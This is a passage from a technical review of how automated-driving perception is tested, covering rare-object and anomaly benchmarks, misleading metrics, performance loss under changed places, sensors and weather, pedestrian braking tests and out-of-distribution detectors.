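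A shared benchmark can come close to this by using objects that are missing from the best-known training sets. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) did so for a lidar benchmark in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*. They checked the miscellaneous objects in their own training data and the debris and movable objects in nuScenes, a widely used public driving data set, and picked objects that appear in neither.

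### Staging, searching and mining

Four older camera benchmarks show the main ways of obtaining rare objects. The sizes are those that Nekrasov and colleagues list.

| Benchmark | Year | Source of the objects | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 2016 | Placed on streets | 1,068 |
| Fishyscapes | 2019 | Lost and Found images; objects pasted into street scenes | 275; 1,000 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | 2021 | Web photographs; objects placed on streets | 100; 382 |
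| CODA | 2022 | Found in existing driving data | 1,500 |

CODA's images were selected because they contain rare objects. As a result, its classes are often about ten times as common as SearchAD's classes are in unselected data. The test also lacks any object that the selection method missed.

For SearchAD, annotators looked at all 423,798 images from eleven existing data sets and drew more than 513,000 boxes around rare objects and scenes. They averaged more than a minute per image, and the whole project took eight months. The 30 rarest classes each appear in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some appear in fewer than 50. Only 56 of the 90 classes appear in the nuScenes part of those images.

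STU consists mostly of staged recordings. Two people watched for traffic at the ends of a quiet road while a third put down objects such as a chair, a bucket or a computer monitor, and a fourth drove past at up to 50 km/h. If a car approached, they stopped recording and removed the object. The team made 68 recordings this way and added two recordings of objects it came across on public roads. Of these 70, 19 have public labels and 51 form a hidden test set.

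*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) combines staged and naturally occurring objects in a newer lidar and camera dataset. It has 12,661 frames from 52 drives, including some at night, in rain and in snow, and 33 of the drives contain unknown objects.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recordings that Waymo selected from its own driving logs. They fall into eleven categories, such as construction zones, vehicles cutting in and foreign objects on the road. In one sample of 6.4 million miles, automatic rules and a language model picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of these, or 0.03% of the sample. The rules use labels from Waymo's detection and tracking software, so they may overlook scenes in which that software missed the object.

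### How a good score can hide a tyre in the lane

In lidar benchmarks, the detector gives every laser point an anomaly score, which should be high if the point belongs to an unknown object. Researchers rank the points from highest to lowest score and, at each truly anomalous point, calculate what share of the points so far are anomalous. Average precision is the average of these shares, and it is 100% if all the anomalous points rank above the others.

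The false-positive rate at 95% detection, where lower is better, uses a single threshold instead. Researchers lower the threshold until it flags 95% of the anomalous points, then measure the share of ordinary points that it also flags.

A detector can have an excellent average precision and false-positive rate at 95% detection while missing an object that the car then hits. Suppose a test contains 100,000 points, of which 960 are on a sofa and 40 are on a tyre in the lane. The detector gives the sofa's points the highest scores and the tyre's points the lowest. Its average precision is 96%, because precision is 100% at each sofa point and close to zero at the tyre points. Its false-positive rate at 95% detection is zero, because 950 sofa points are enough to reach 95%.

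An average over classes has the same weakness. If a detector scores 80% on 89 classes and zero on tyres, its average over all 90 is 79.1%. Counting objects reveals the miss, because the detector found only one of two. STU therefore also reports the share of objects matched. An object counts as matched if it and a detection share more than half of all the points that belong to either.

The two point scores can also rank methods differently. In Yan and colleagues' tests, the method with the highest average precision (12.6%) had a false-positive rate of 100%. It ranked some unknown objects near the top, but more than 5% of the anomalous points scored so low that a threshold catching 95% of all anomalous points would also flag every normal point. The method with the lowest false-positive rate, 33%, had an average precision of only 4.4%.

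Average precision also depends on how common anomalies are. When anomalous points are rarer, more of the points ranked highly are ordinary ones, so the score falls even if the detector is no worse. This makes scores hard to compare between benchmarks. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list results for a simple method that flags points for which no known class has a strong score. Its average precision was 54% on SemanticKITTI, an ordinary lidar data set whose leftover classes served as the unknown objects, and 2% on STU. Its false-positive rate, which does not depend on how common anomalies are, differed much less (48% and 69%).

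### Results on lidar benchmarks

Scores on STU have risen quickly since its launch in 2025. The table compares the best baseline for each measure with the detector that had the highest average precision in 2026. Jiang, Cao and colleagues' detector, described in *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (2026), scored highest on the public recordings, and Li and colleagues' detector scored highest on the hidden ones.

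| STU recordings | Measure | Best baseline at launch | Leading detector in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Average precision | 6.9% | 90.0% |
| Public | False-positive rate at 95% detection | 37% | 0.08% |
| Public | Objects matched | 26.6% | 65.7% |
| Hidden | Average precision | 5.2% | 61.3% |
| Hidden | False-positive rate at 95% detection | 58% | 3.3% |
| Hidden | Objects matched | 26.1% | 25.6% |

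On the hidden recordings, average precision rose twelvefold while the share of objects matched stayed the same, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Judging by the published scores, the baseline reported about 90 false objects for each one it matched, compared with 1.5 for Li and colleagues' detector. That detector matched 50.5% of the objects in the public recordings, about twice its share in the hidden ones, so Jiang and colleagues' result may also be lower on hidden data.

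Even a false-positive rate of 0.08% produces many false alarms, because ordinary points far outnumber anomalous ones. *ReinSeg* (2026) reports 193.9 million scored points in the public recordings, of which 87,499 are anomalous. At 95% detection, a rate of 0.08% means about 155,000 false points and 83,000 correct ones, so roughly two in three flagged points are false alarms. Grouping points into objects removes many of these. Jiang and colleagues' detector reported 331 false objects in 1,960 scans, along with 1,531 correct ones. In a car whose lidar makes ten scans a second, that would be more than one false object per second, before tracking software removes those that appear only briefly.

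The same detector failed to match about 800 of some 2,330 objects, counting each object once per scan, though it may have found part of some of them. The detector combines two methods. The first looks for points that fit no known class, and the second looks for departures from the patterns of normal scenes. When Jiang and colleagues trained the two separately, the first completely missed 678 objects and the second completely missed 497. Both methods missed 429 of these objects. They started from the same pretrained network and used the same lidar, so this is another case where a second channel helps much less than it would if the errors were independent.

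STU is also a smaller test than its number of scans suggests. No recording has more than nine unknown objects, so the 19 public recordings contain at most 171. Even if a detector found every one, the 3/n rule would only support the claim that its miss rate is below about 1.8%, and only for objects like these.

The scoring also leaves out the hardest cases, because Nekrasov and colleagues count only objects within 50 metres that return at least five laser points. A car at 110 km/h covers 50 metres in 1.6 seconds and normally needs a longer distance to stop, so a good score at this range is not enough for a motorway. Most of STU's objects are less than a metre high and return fewer than 50 points on average. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) examines camera videos in which most obstacles are also small.

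Results on DriveOSS are much weaker. LIDO, its best detector overall, had an average precision of 27.5% on STU's public recordings but 4.4% on DriveOSS, even though DriveOSS has more anomalous points per frame. Weather and light may explain part of the drop, since DriveOSS includes night, rain and snow, while Yan and colleagues describe STU as limited to clear daytime driving. Yan and colleagues did not test the detectors from Li and colleagues or Jiang and colleagues, so it is unclear how much of the progress on STU would carry over to DriveOSS.

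### Common and rare classes in the same model

Rarity also affects how well the software recognises objects it has learned. Li and colleagues explain that roads and buildings supply most of the points in lidar data while bicycles supply very few, and that a network trained on such data tends to favour the common classes. Yan and colleagues report scores for one lidar model that differ widely between known classes. The scores measure the overlap between predicted and labelled points after the model has moved suspicious points to an "unknown" class.

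| Known class | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| Building | 75.3% |
| Car | 41.5% |
| Person | 29.5% |
| Bicycle | 9.8% |
| Motorcycle | 1.5% |
| Motorcyclist | 0% |

The model averaged 20.8% over 19 known classes but failed completely on motorcyclists, which the average alone does not show. Rarity is probably not the only cause, because bicycles and motorcycles are also smaller and thinner than buildings and cars. Researchers would have to compare common and rare objects of similar size at the same distance to separate the effects of rarity and size.

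### Scores that take danger into account

Li and colleagues show a lidar program labelling an armchair on the road as part of the road surface. Nekrasov and colleagues show one labelling a chair as a vehicle. Both programs failed to recognise an unknown object, so an anomaly benchmark counts both as errors. But a car would drive into the armchair, and would probably brake for the chair labelled as a vehicle.

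Yan and colleagues account for danger by counting an unknown object only if it is on or right beside a surface where cars drive. They ignore fixtures farther away, such as benches. This in effect gives each object a weight of one or zero. A finer score would weight each object by the chance that missing it causes harm, which is h in the risk sum.

Suppose a car passes 100 rubbish bags on the verge and ten tyres in its lane, and detects 99 of the bags and five of the tyres. Its unweighted detection rate is 94.5%. If missing a tyre is 100 times as likely to cause harm as missing a bag, and each tyre is weighted accordingly, the rate is 54.5%. The weights are hard to choose because the danger from a tyre depends on the car's speed and planned path.

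Waymo's benchmark avoids this problem by scoring the planned path instead of the detected objects. For each scene, trained raters judge three possible five-second paths, each of which starts with ten points. They deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency, and can deduct more if several faults occur together. A planner that closely follows a rated path receives that path's score, and one that strays receives less, down to a minimum of four points. Xu and colleagues argue that this works where collision-based scores do not, because the time to a collision is hard to define for obstacles such as a flock of birds, and leaving the road may be the right way to avoid a crash.

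However, the score gives little weight to danger. A single safety fault loses only twice as many points as needless braking, and a plan that turns the wrong way still gets four points. If one plan in a hundred fell from ten points to four, the average would drop by only about 0.06. The best early entry that Xu and colleagues describe scored 7.986. *FROST-Drive* (2026) lists a best score of 8.043 in January 2026, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) raised the published record to 8.135 by October. The best score could therefore have risen by the full 0.15 even if the newer planner were worse in the most dangerous scenes.

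### Pasted and simulated objects

Inserting artificial objects into real recordings is cheaper and safer than placing real objects on a road. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), which introduced LIDO, built test sets by inserting computer models of objects into real lidar scans from three driving data sets and adjusting the inserted points to suit each sensor. Yan and colleagues argue that this method can't fully reproduce how different materials reflect laser light, or the noise and gaps in real measurements.

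Artificial objects work well as training material. Li and colleagues raised random patches of road into irregular bumps and labelled them as unknown objects. A detector trained with these bumps as its only unknown objects reached an average precision of 67% on the real ones in STU. A detector trained instead with real objects left over from the training data, such as bins and parking meters, reached only 2%. Li and colleagues suggest that the leftover objects are too alike, so the detector learns those particular objects. Training with both, but giving the leftover objects less certain labels, gave 74%.

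Test data needs to be more realistic than training data. An artificial bump can teach a network to notice anything that rises from the road, even if no such bump exists, but a miss rate measured on artificial tyres is useful only if the system misses real tyres equally often. Miss rates measured in fully simulated scenes may also differ from real ones, since *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) describes a large gap between simulated and real sensor data. Video generated by neural networks called world models may look more convincing to people, but a detector may respond to details that people do not notice.

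Engineers could check a simulator by staging some objects on a real road, recreating the same scenes in the simulator and comparing the misses object by object. Comparing average miss rates would not be enough, because a system that missed tyres on the road and sofas in the simulator could have the same overall miss rate in both tests.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from huge collections of images paired with text, so they may recognise objects that developers never labelled in driving data. SearchAD tests whether they can find such objects in recordings. The model receives a description, such as "pedestrian with sticks or crutches", and ranks all the test images by how well they match it.

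Without training on SearchAD, the best model reached a mean average precision of 14.3%. This is far better than chance, which would give about 0.05% for a class that appears in 50 of 100,000 images, but still poor for a search tool. If 50 images show an object, the model's first 50 results would include about nine of them on average. Searching with example pictures instead of words gave 8.3% at best. The models returned medical vehicles when asked for medical staff, and mistook dirty windscreens for fog. Training one of the weaker models on SearchAD's labels raised its score from 9.1% to 12.1%.

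Mobileye's Meteor also relies on searching recordings for a described situation. Its search may work better than the models in SearchAD, but Embacher and colleagues' results are a reason to ask for its miss rate. A search that misses most examples of a hazard could make the software's weakness seem rarer than it is.

Results for driving are mixed. Xu and colleagues describe three planners based on vision-language models, which scored 7.56, 7.74 and 7.99 on Waymo's benchmark. Two diffusion planners, which generate paths by gradually removing noise, scored 7.72 and 7.78. The best planner used a vision-language model, but the other two vision-language planners did worse than the better diffusion planner. The planners also had different training data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the language models. Recognising an object may also not be enough, because such a model's driving may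 not match its reasoning about the scene, as the title of *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* suggests.

A model may also leave out a hazard because its instructions concern something else. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. The models reported the second finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. The effect also appeared in 36 written driving scenarios but was weaker, apparently because the hazards were more conspicuous.

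This is limited evidence about cars, because the driving scenarios were text and two of the models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, were already old in 2026. The size of the effect varied from almost none to complete across all seven models in the study. But the results suggest a problem for developers who ask a vision-language model a narrow question, such as what the vehicle ahead is doing. A benchmark whose questions name each rare object would not reveal this problem. In a trial with 24 scenarios, Shin found that a second, open-ended check recovered every omitted finding.

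### Frequencies and objects nobody listed

A safety case needs the frequency of each hazard as well as the miss rate, but benchmarks are a poor source for these frequencies. In STU, the team determined the frequency of unknown objects by placing them on the road. SearchAD keeps the natural frequencies of its eleven source data sets, but these depend on where and why people made the recordings; 76% of its training images with caravans come from a single traffic-sign data set. Waymo's 0.03% is a share of real driving, but it combines eleven categories, including hazards as different as motorway cut-ins and flooded roads.

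Crash statistics don't fill this gap. Nekrasov and colleagues cite an estimate by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety that debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014. But the number of crashes depends on how often drivers avoided debris as well as how often they encountered it, so an engineer can't use it to calculate how many tyres a car will encounter per million miles.

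A benchmark also provides no evidence about objects it does not include. SearchAD's 90 classes cover office chairs, wheelbarrows and statues of elephants, but not loose tyres or people lying in the road. STU requires no list of classes, because the detector has to flag anything unfamiliar. But its staged objects are things that one person can carry into the road and quickly remove when a car comes, which rules out fallen trees and overturned lorries.

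## Experiments with changed weather, places and appearance

Cars and pedestrians appear in every driving data set, but they look different in fog, in another country or through another camera. To measure how much worse a perception model does when conditions change, researchers test the same model in both the old and new conditions and compare its scores. They also need the score of a model trained for the new conditions to tell whether the first model did worse in fog, for example, because it wasn't trained on fog or because fog makes perception harder for any model.

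Most published experiments of this kind use research models, and some test driver assistance in cars sold to the public. Companies with driverless fleets seldom publish such results.

### A German detector on American roads

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained lidar detectors on one public data set and tested them on another, using five data sets in all. The oldest, KITTI, was recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany, in clear weather and daylight. The others come from American cities, and one also covers Singapore. The score is average precision for cars, which counts a detection as correct only if its three-dimensional box overlaps the true box by more than 70%.

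A detector trained on KITTI scored 68.9% on KITTI but only 12.3% on Waymo's American data. The same design scored 67.9% on Waymo's data when trained on it, so that data was not inherently much harder.

The main cause was the difference in car size. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck about five metres long, while Germany's was a four-metre hatchback. A lidar measures only the near side of a car, so the detector has to estimate the rest from its training data, which contained German cars. Detectors trained elsewhere found the cars in KITTI but drew the boxes badly. When Wang and colleagues accepted boxes with less than 40% overlap, these detectors did about as well on KITTI as the one trained there.

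Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they rescaled the cars in the old training data to the average car size in the new location and retrained the detector, which required no new labels. In the second, they retrained the detector on ten labelled scenes from the new location.

| Trained on | Tested on | No change | Car sizes corrected | Ten new scenes | Trained on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
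| KITTI | Waymo | 12.3% | 49.4% | 55.3% | 67.9% |
| KITTI | Argoverse | 22.3% | 38.2% | 37.3% | 44.2% |
| Waymo | KITTI | 13.2% | 47.1% | 51.8% | 68.9% |
| Argoverse | KITTI | 31.4% | 40.5% | 42.8% | 68.9% |

Adding the average size difference to each predicted box hardly helped and often made the score worse. The detector already adjusts its boxes a little to the cars it detects, so the addition overcorrects.

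A badly drawn box is usually less dangerous than a missed object, because a car can brake for a truck whose length it has misjudged. The fall from 68.9% to 12.3% therefore exaggerates the danger of using the detector in a new place. But the study scored only cars, and a correction based on sales figures doesn't help detect an unfamiliar animal or style of roadworks. Besides covering different places, the data sets used different sensors, and Waymo's included rain and night.

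### A different lidar or camera position

The same experiments give some indication of how changing the lidar affects detection. The nuScenes cars carried a single lidar with 32 beams, and Waymo's data contain about ten times as many laser points per car. A detector trained on Waymo's data scored 67.9% on that data but 13.7% on nuScenes. A detector trained on nuScenes reached only 21.2% there, so retraining could recover less than eight of the 54 points lost. The nuScenes detector scored 30.8% on Waymo's data, higher than its score on nuScenes.

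Wang and colleagues conclude that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training. If they are right, a company that switches to a sparser lidar can't rely on retraining to restore its old detection rate. The comparison doesn't prove their conclusion, because the cities and weather changed along with the lidar.

Simulation can separate these causes. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) introduces a benchmark that renders the same driving scenes with different camera arrangements. The traffic and light stay the same, so any difference in score comes from the cameras. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) sets a harder task, in which lidar detectors must work on drones and legged robots as well as cars, so the viewpoint, motion and pattern of laser points all change. The challenge's organisers report that methods developed for adapting detectors from one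 car data set to another work only in limited settings. Mounting a lidar higher on a new model of van is a much smaller change of the same kind.

### Real fog, night, rain and snow

The standard weather test on real images is ACDC, a set of 4,006 photographs from Swiss roads, divided about equally between fog, night, rain and snow. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) used it to test networks that assign every pixel to a class such as road or person. The score measures the overlap between predicted and labelled pixels, averaged over 19 classes.

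The network HRNet scored 80.4% on Cityscapes, a set of street images taken in clear daylight. The table shows its scores in bad conditions before and after training on ACDC.

| HRNet trained on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 38.4% | 20.6% | 44.8% | 35.1% | 35.3% |
| ACDC | 74.7% | 65.3% | 77.7% | 76.3% | 75.0% |

Retraining recovered 40 of the 45 points, so the images contained most of the information the network needed. Night remained the hardest condition. Training on both sets gave 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, so training the network on bad weather did not reduce its performance in good weather.

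Some of the original loss may be due to Swiss roads and a different camera rather than the weather. ACDC includes a clear-weather photograph of each scene, which could separate these causes, but the researchers labelled only the bad-weather images.

Scores in clear weather also poorly predicted which network would perform better when conditions changed. With training on Cityscapes alone, HRNet scored lower on ACDC than the older RefineNet, which scored 43.7%. After both were trained on ACDC, HRNet scored almost ten points higher than RefineNet.

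Unlabelled images from the new conditions helped less than a small set of labelled ones. Sakaridis and colleagues tried eight methods that adapt a network with unlabelled images, and only two improved on the unadapted network's 38.0%. The better of the two reached 45.7%. Training on 100 labelled images gave 47.1%, and training on all 1,600 gave 55.3%. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per image, so 100 images would take about 330 hours.

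Training on one kind of bad weather also helped in others. A network trained only on fog scored 63.5% in rain, compared with 50.0% for the same design trained in clear weather and 73.5% for one trained on rain. Developers without snow data may therefore benefit from fog data. Training on daytime conditions helped less in darkness. No network trained on a single daytime condition scored above 46.0% at night, while one trained on night images scored 59.2%.

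### Whether artificial fog predicts real fog

Foggy data are scarce, so researchers often add fog to clear images. The usual method calculates how much of an object's light gets through the fog and how much light the fog itself adds. If J is the brightness of a pixel in the clear image, A the brightness of the fog, and d the distance to the object, the new brightness is

I = J t + A (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

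where β is larger in denser fog. With visibility of 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre, so only 22% of the light from a pedestrian 50 metres away reaches the camera directly. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, which leaves about 5%. The fog also reflects some of the pulse, and if this reflection is stronger than the one from the pedestrian, the lidar reports the fog instead.

Images made this way can look convincing. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) introduced a version called Clear2Fog, and people preferred its images to those of an established method in 93% of 440 comparisons. The researchers then trained detectors on up to 270,000 of Waymo's images with added fog and retrained them on real fog. With the usual settings, these detectors did worse in real fog than detectors trained only on real fog, because they had kept patterns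 learned from the artificial fog. Raising the learning rate tenfold, which lets retraining overwrite more of what a network has learned, turned the loss into a gain of at most 1.2 percentage points in average precision.

ACDC gave a similar result. A network trained on Cityscapes images with artificial fog scored 45.6% in real fog, slightly below the 46.4% scored by the best network trained on the clear originals. Another network, trained on real foggy images of Zurich as well as the artificial fog, scored 51.2%.

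These results concern training, and artificial test images have to meet a stricter standard. Even the choice of fog model can change the test results. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) calculated fog's effect on lidar from droplet sizes instead of from visibility alone. This changed detection scores by roughly 8 to 10% in dense fog, but the two methods gave similar scores in moderate fog.

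Mohamed and Huang point out that fewer people and vehicles are out in thick fog, while an artificially fogged image keeps the traffic of a clear day. *FogDrive* (2026), which presents a simulated data set with three densities of fog, advises checking any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog. The first version of the data set has no labelled pedestrians.

Artificial fog is therefore useful for comparing detectors and finding weaknesses, but the evidence so far does not support using it to predict a miss rate in real fog. Artificial rain also needs to be checked against real rain, since a realistic image of falling rain may still lack the drops on the lens.

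### Reflective clothing on the test track

Pedestrians' clothing also varies, and its effect has been tested on cars already on sale. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes the IIHS track test in which two of three cars never slowed for a dummy with reflective strips. All three cars had forward-facing cameras, and two also had radar. Each car approached at 25 miles per hour as a dummy crossed from the near or far side of the road, wearing one of four outfits under one of three levels of street lighting. Two further conditions used high beams and black clothing.

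Each car had up to three runs in each of the 26 conditions. The researchers stopped testing a condition early if the car failed to respond in two runs in a row, or came almost to a stop in two. The Honda CR-V collided in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59, and the Subaru Forester in 2% of 53.

IIHS also published the average speed reduction for each outfit. The table shows the results with low beams for the two cars that did badly.

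| Car | Street lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The same reflective jacket made the Mazda brake harder on an unlit road and stopped the Honda from braking under bright lights. Each percentage averages only about four to six runs, so the smaller differences may be chance. The zeros for reflective strips are more reliable because they come from about a dozen runs per car. The overall collision rates apply only to the mix of outfits and lighting that IIHS chose for the experiment, which no real road would match.

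Before this test, the Honda had earned IIHS's "advanced" rating for avoiding pedestrians at night. The dummy in the rating test always wears a black shirt and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that such a fixed target may encourage manufacturers to design their software too narrowly. They also suggest that the software may have processed strips on black clothing as separate pieces instead of a person, and that the fluorescent fabric of real work clothes might prevent this.

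Later that year, AAA tested real work clothes for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Four newer cars approached a crossing dummy at the same speed on an unlit track. The table shows how many times each car avoided the dummy.

| Car | Ordinary clothes | High-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
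| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The total hardly changed, but the Honda went from braking in three of five runs to neither warning nor braking in any of five. If clothing made no difference, all three responses would fall in the five runs with ordinary clothes about 8% of the time, so this result alone could be due to chance. The IIHS results for another Honda make chance a less likely explanation. In daylight, the Accord avoided the dummy in all ten runs, including five with high-visibility clothes. Its problem was with the combination of darkness and reflective material, which testing each separately would not reveal.

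Darkness alone also weakens automatic braking in many cars. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* analyses 5,894 IIHS test runs with 212 vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023. On average, the cars braked later and slowed less at night with low beams than by day or with high beams. The analysis leaves out runs in which the car did not brake automatically, so it probably understates the effect of darkness.

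### Children and other groups

Research models miss children much more often than adults. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight public pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images and compared their miss rates for different groups of pedestrians. They counted only people at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed.

| Group | Average miss rate |
|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% |
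| Children | 43.9% |
| Men | 20.3% |
| Women | 21.5% |
| Light-skinned people | 30.2% |
| Dark-skinned people | 29.7% |

The difference between adults and children was statistically significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and data set. At night, the detectors missed 63% of children and 38% of adults, and 37% of women and 33% of men. There was almost no difference between women and men by day. The overall difference between skin tones was not significant, and only one data set had skin-tone labels.

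Better detectors still missed children more often than adults. Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate for adults, missed 5% of adults and 27% of children, while the least accurate missed 45% of adults and 61% of children. Children made up only 3% of the people with age labels, so they hardly affect a detector's overall miss rate.

Li and colleagues think children's small size in the image is a likely cause, since missed pedestrians of all ages tended to be small. Children's rarity in the training data could also contribute.

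A pedestrian's posture and surroundings also affect detection. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested five pedestrian detectors and three versions of YOLOv12, a newer general-purpose detector. Hiding the lower body reduced the detection rate more than hiding the head or upper body. This fits Mobileye's example of a model that seemed to rely on seeing a person's legs, and it is worrying because a parked car can hide the legs of someone stepping out from behind it.

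These are miss rates for single images from one camera, so a car's miss rate for a whole encounter should be far lower. The ratio of the miss rate for children to that for adults could persist or grow if the detector misses the same small child in frame after frame.

### Larger models and broader training

Much larger models have narrowed some of these gaps. Vision foundation models learn general features from enormous collections of images before being trained for a particular task. In *Rein++*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained several to label street scenes from a video game, then tested them on three sets of real street images. Six earlier methods had average overlap scores between 40.8% and 55.9%. A foundation model called DINOv2 reached 65.5%, even though the researchers left it unchanged and trained only a small network on its output.

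Model size alone did not explain the improvement. The largest model, with six billion parameters, averaged 61.1%, and a giant version of DINOv2 scored slightly below the smaller one. Adjusting a small number of extra parameters helped more, raising the best score on Cityscapes to 71.9%. Adapting the model with unlabelled Cityscapes images then raised it to 78.2%. That is close to HRNet's 80.4% after training on real Cityscapes labels, although the two scores come from different test images. Adaptation without labels thus worked far better here than in the ACDC experiments of 2021.

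A foundation model can also lose its advantage when its final training data are too uniform. In *U-SEG* (2026), DINOv2 models trained on Cityscapes did worse than ResNet50, a basic older network. On a more varied set of images, a small version of DINOv2 easily beat ResNet50. Longer training and several other changes did not solve the problem, and the researchers concluded that Cityscapes lacks diversity.

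Variety in training data can also partly replace quantity. Mohamed and Huang found that detectors trained on fog of mixed density needed only 75% as many images to match detectors trained on a single density. Together, these studies suggest that broad data explains the progress better than model size does. However, they report average scores over common classes, and none shows that a larger model closes the gap for children at night or for people in reflective clothing. A foundation model's pretraining data may also have included pictures of the test cities, in which case the test understates how much performance drops in a new place.

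### How far the results apply to company systems

One objection to these experiments is that public research models are less capable than the companies' models. The KITTI detector was trained on 3,712 scenes, while a robotaxi company can use data from millions of miles of driving. Many of the pedestrian detectors were several years old when Li and colleagues tested them, and they ran without lidar or tracking software. These differences are a good reason not to apply a 44% miss rate for children to a robotaxi.

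The objection is weaker against the general pattern. The cars in the IIHS and AAA tests had finished commercial systems, and some still failed when the dummy's clothing was changed. Those systems use cheaper sensors than a robotaxi and have a driver as backup, so the tests don't show how a driverless fleet would perform either. But they show that a commercial system can do well in a standard test and still have such gaps.

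Companies could settle the matter with their own data. A useful result would include, for example, the detection rate for children at night, the number of children, and the distance at which the system first detected each one. The data would come from the exact software on the road, running in places that were not in its training data.

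## Experiments on detectors that flag unfamiliar input

A perception network can miss people in fog or at night while its output looks just as plausible as in clear daylight. Developers can therefore add an out-of-distribution detector, software that flags input unlike the training data. Hodge and colleagues describe it as one of several checks a vehicle needs while driving, along with checks on sensor data and on the network's response time.

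Unfamiliar input can be harmless, like a strange mural beside the road, and a network can miss an ordinary pedestrian on an ordinary street. Some of the detectors in these experiments flag unfamiliar images and others flag errors directly. A detector can do well at one task and badly at the other.

### Three ways to recognise unfamiliar input

The simplest detectors use the network's own confidence. For each object or pixel, the network calculates a score for every class it has learned and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The detector raises a flag if the highest probability falls below a threshold, which developers might set so that 5% of familiar images are flagged. But the network can only divide its probability among known classes. If it has learned cars, people and roads but not chairs, it may label a chair "car" with 95% confidence. An object that it misses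 altogether gets no score.

Other detectors measure the distance from the training examples. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, did this for networks that assign each pixel to one of 19 classes. They collected up to a million correctly classified training pixels per class and calculated the mean μ and covariance S of the network's 19 output scores for them. For a new pixel with scores o, the distance to its predicted class is

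√((o − μ) S⁻¹ (o − μ)ᵀ)

The covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training pixels hardly vary. Many other detectors apply the same idea to features from inside a network instead of its final scores.

A third family of detectors compares the scene with a learned model of normal driving. Some use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained only on familiar scenes tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the detector flags a scene when the copy differs greatly from the original. Newer detectors use a vision-language model instead. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the model five frames of video and prompt it to answer "Anomaly" or "Normal". Such a model can in principle flag familiar objects in an odd arrangement, such as traffic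 lights on the back of a lorry. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) warns that simple prompting is unreliable, and has the model describe the street, infrastructure, movable objects and surroundings separately before it judges the whole scene.

After the detector flags an input, the vehicle can slow down, stop, hand over control or ask a human for advice. A supervised car can hand over to its driver, while a driverless car can hand over to a simpler backup system, as Runwal and colleagues propose, or contact remote assistance. Slowing down is the least disruptive response and allows more time for the others.

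### How many pixels a network has to discard

Henriksson and colleagues tested what happens when a network discards the pixels with the largest distances. They tested three networks trained on Cityscapes, whose images come mostly from German cities, on the Cityscapes validation images and on three other driving data sets. They measured risk as one minus the overlap between predicted and labelled pixels. Their example of a safety requirement was that each network keep at least half of the pixels with a risk of no more than 15%. The table shows how many pixels each network could keep at that risk.

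| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab with MobileNet | DeepLab with ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2, southern Germany | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

In Karlsruhe, two of the networks met the requirement by discarding a small share of the pixels. On American roads, all three would have had to discard more than 99%, leaving too little of the image to drive by. Even the best network had a risk of 28.6% there when it kept half of its pixels.

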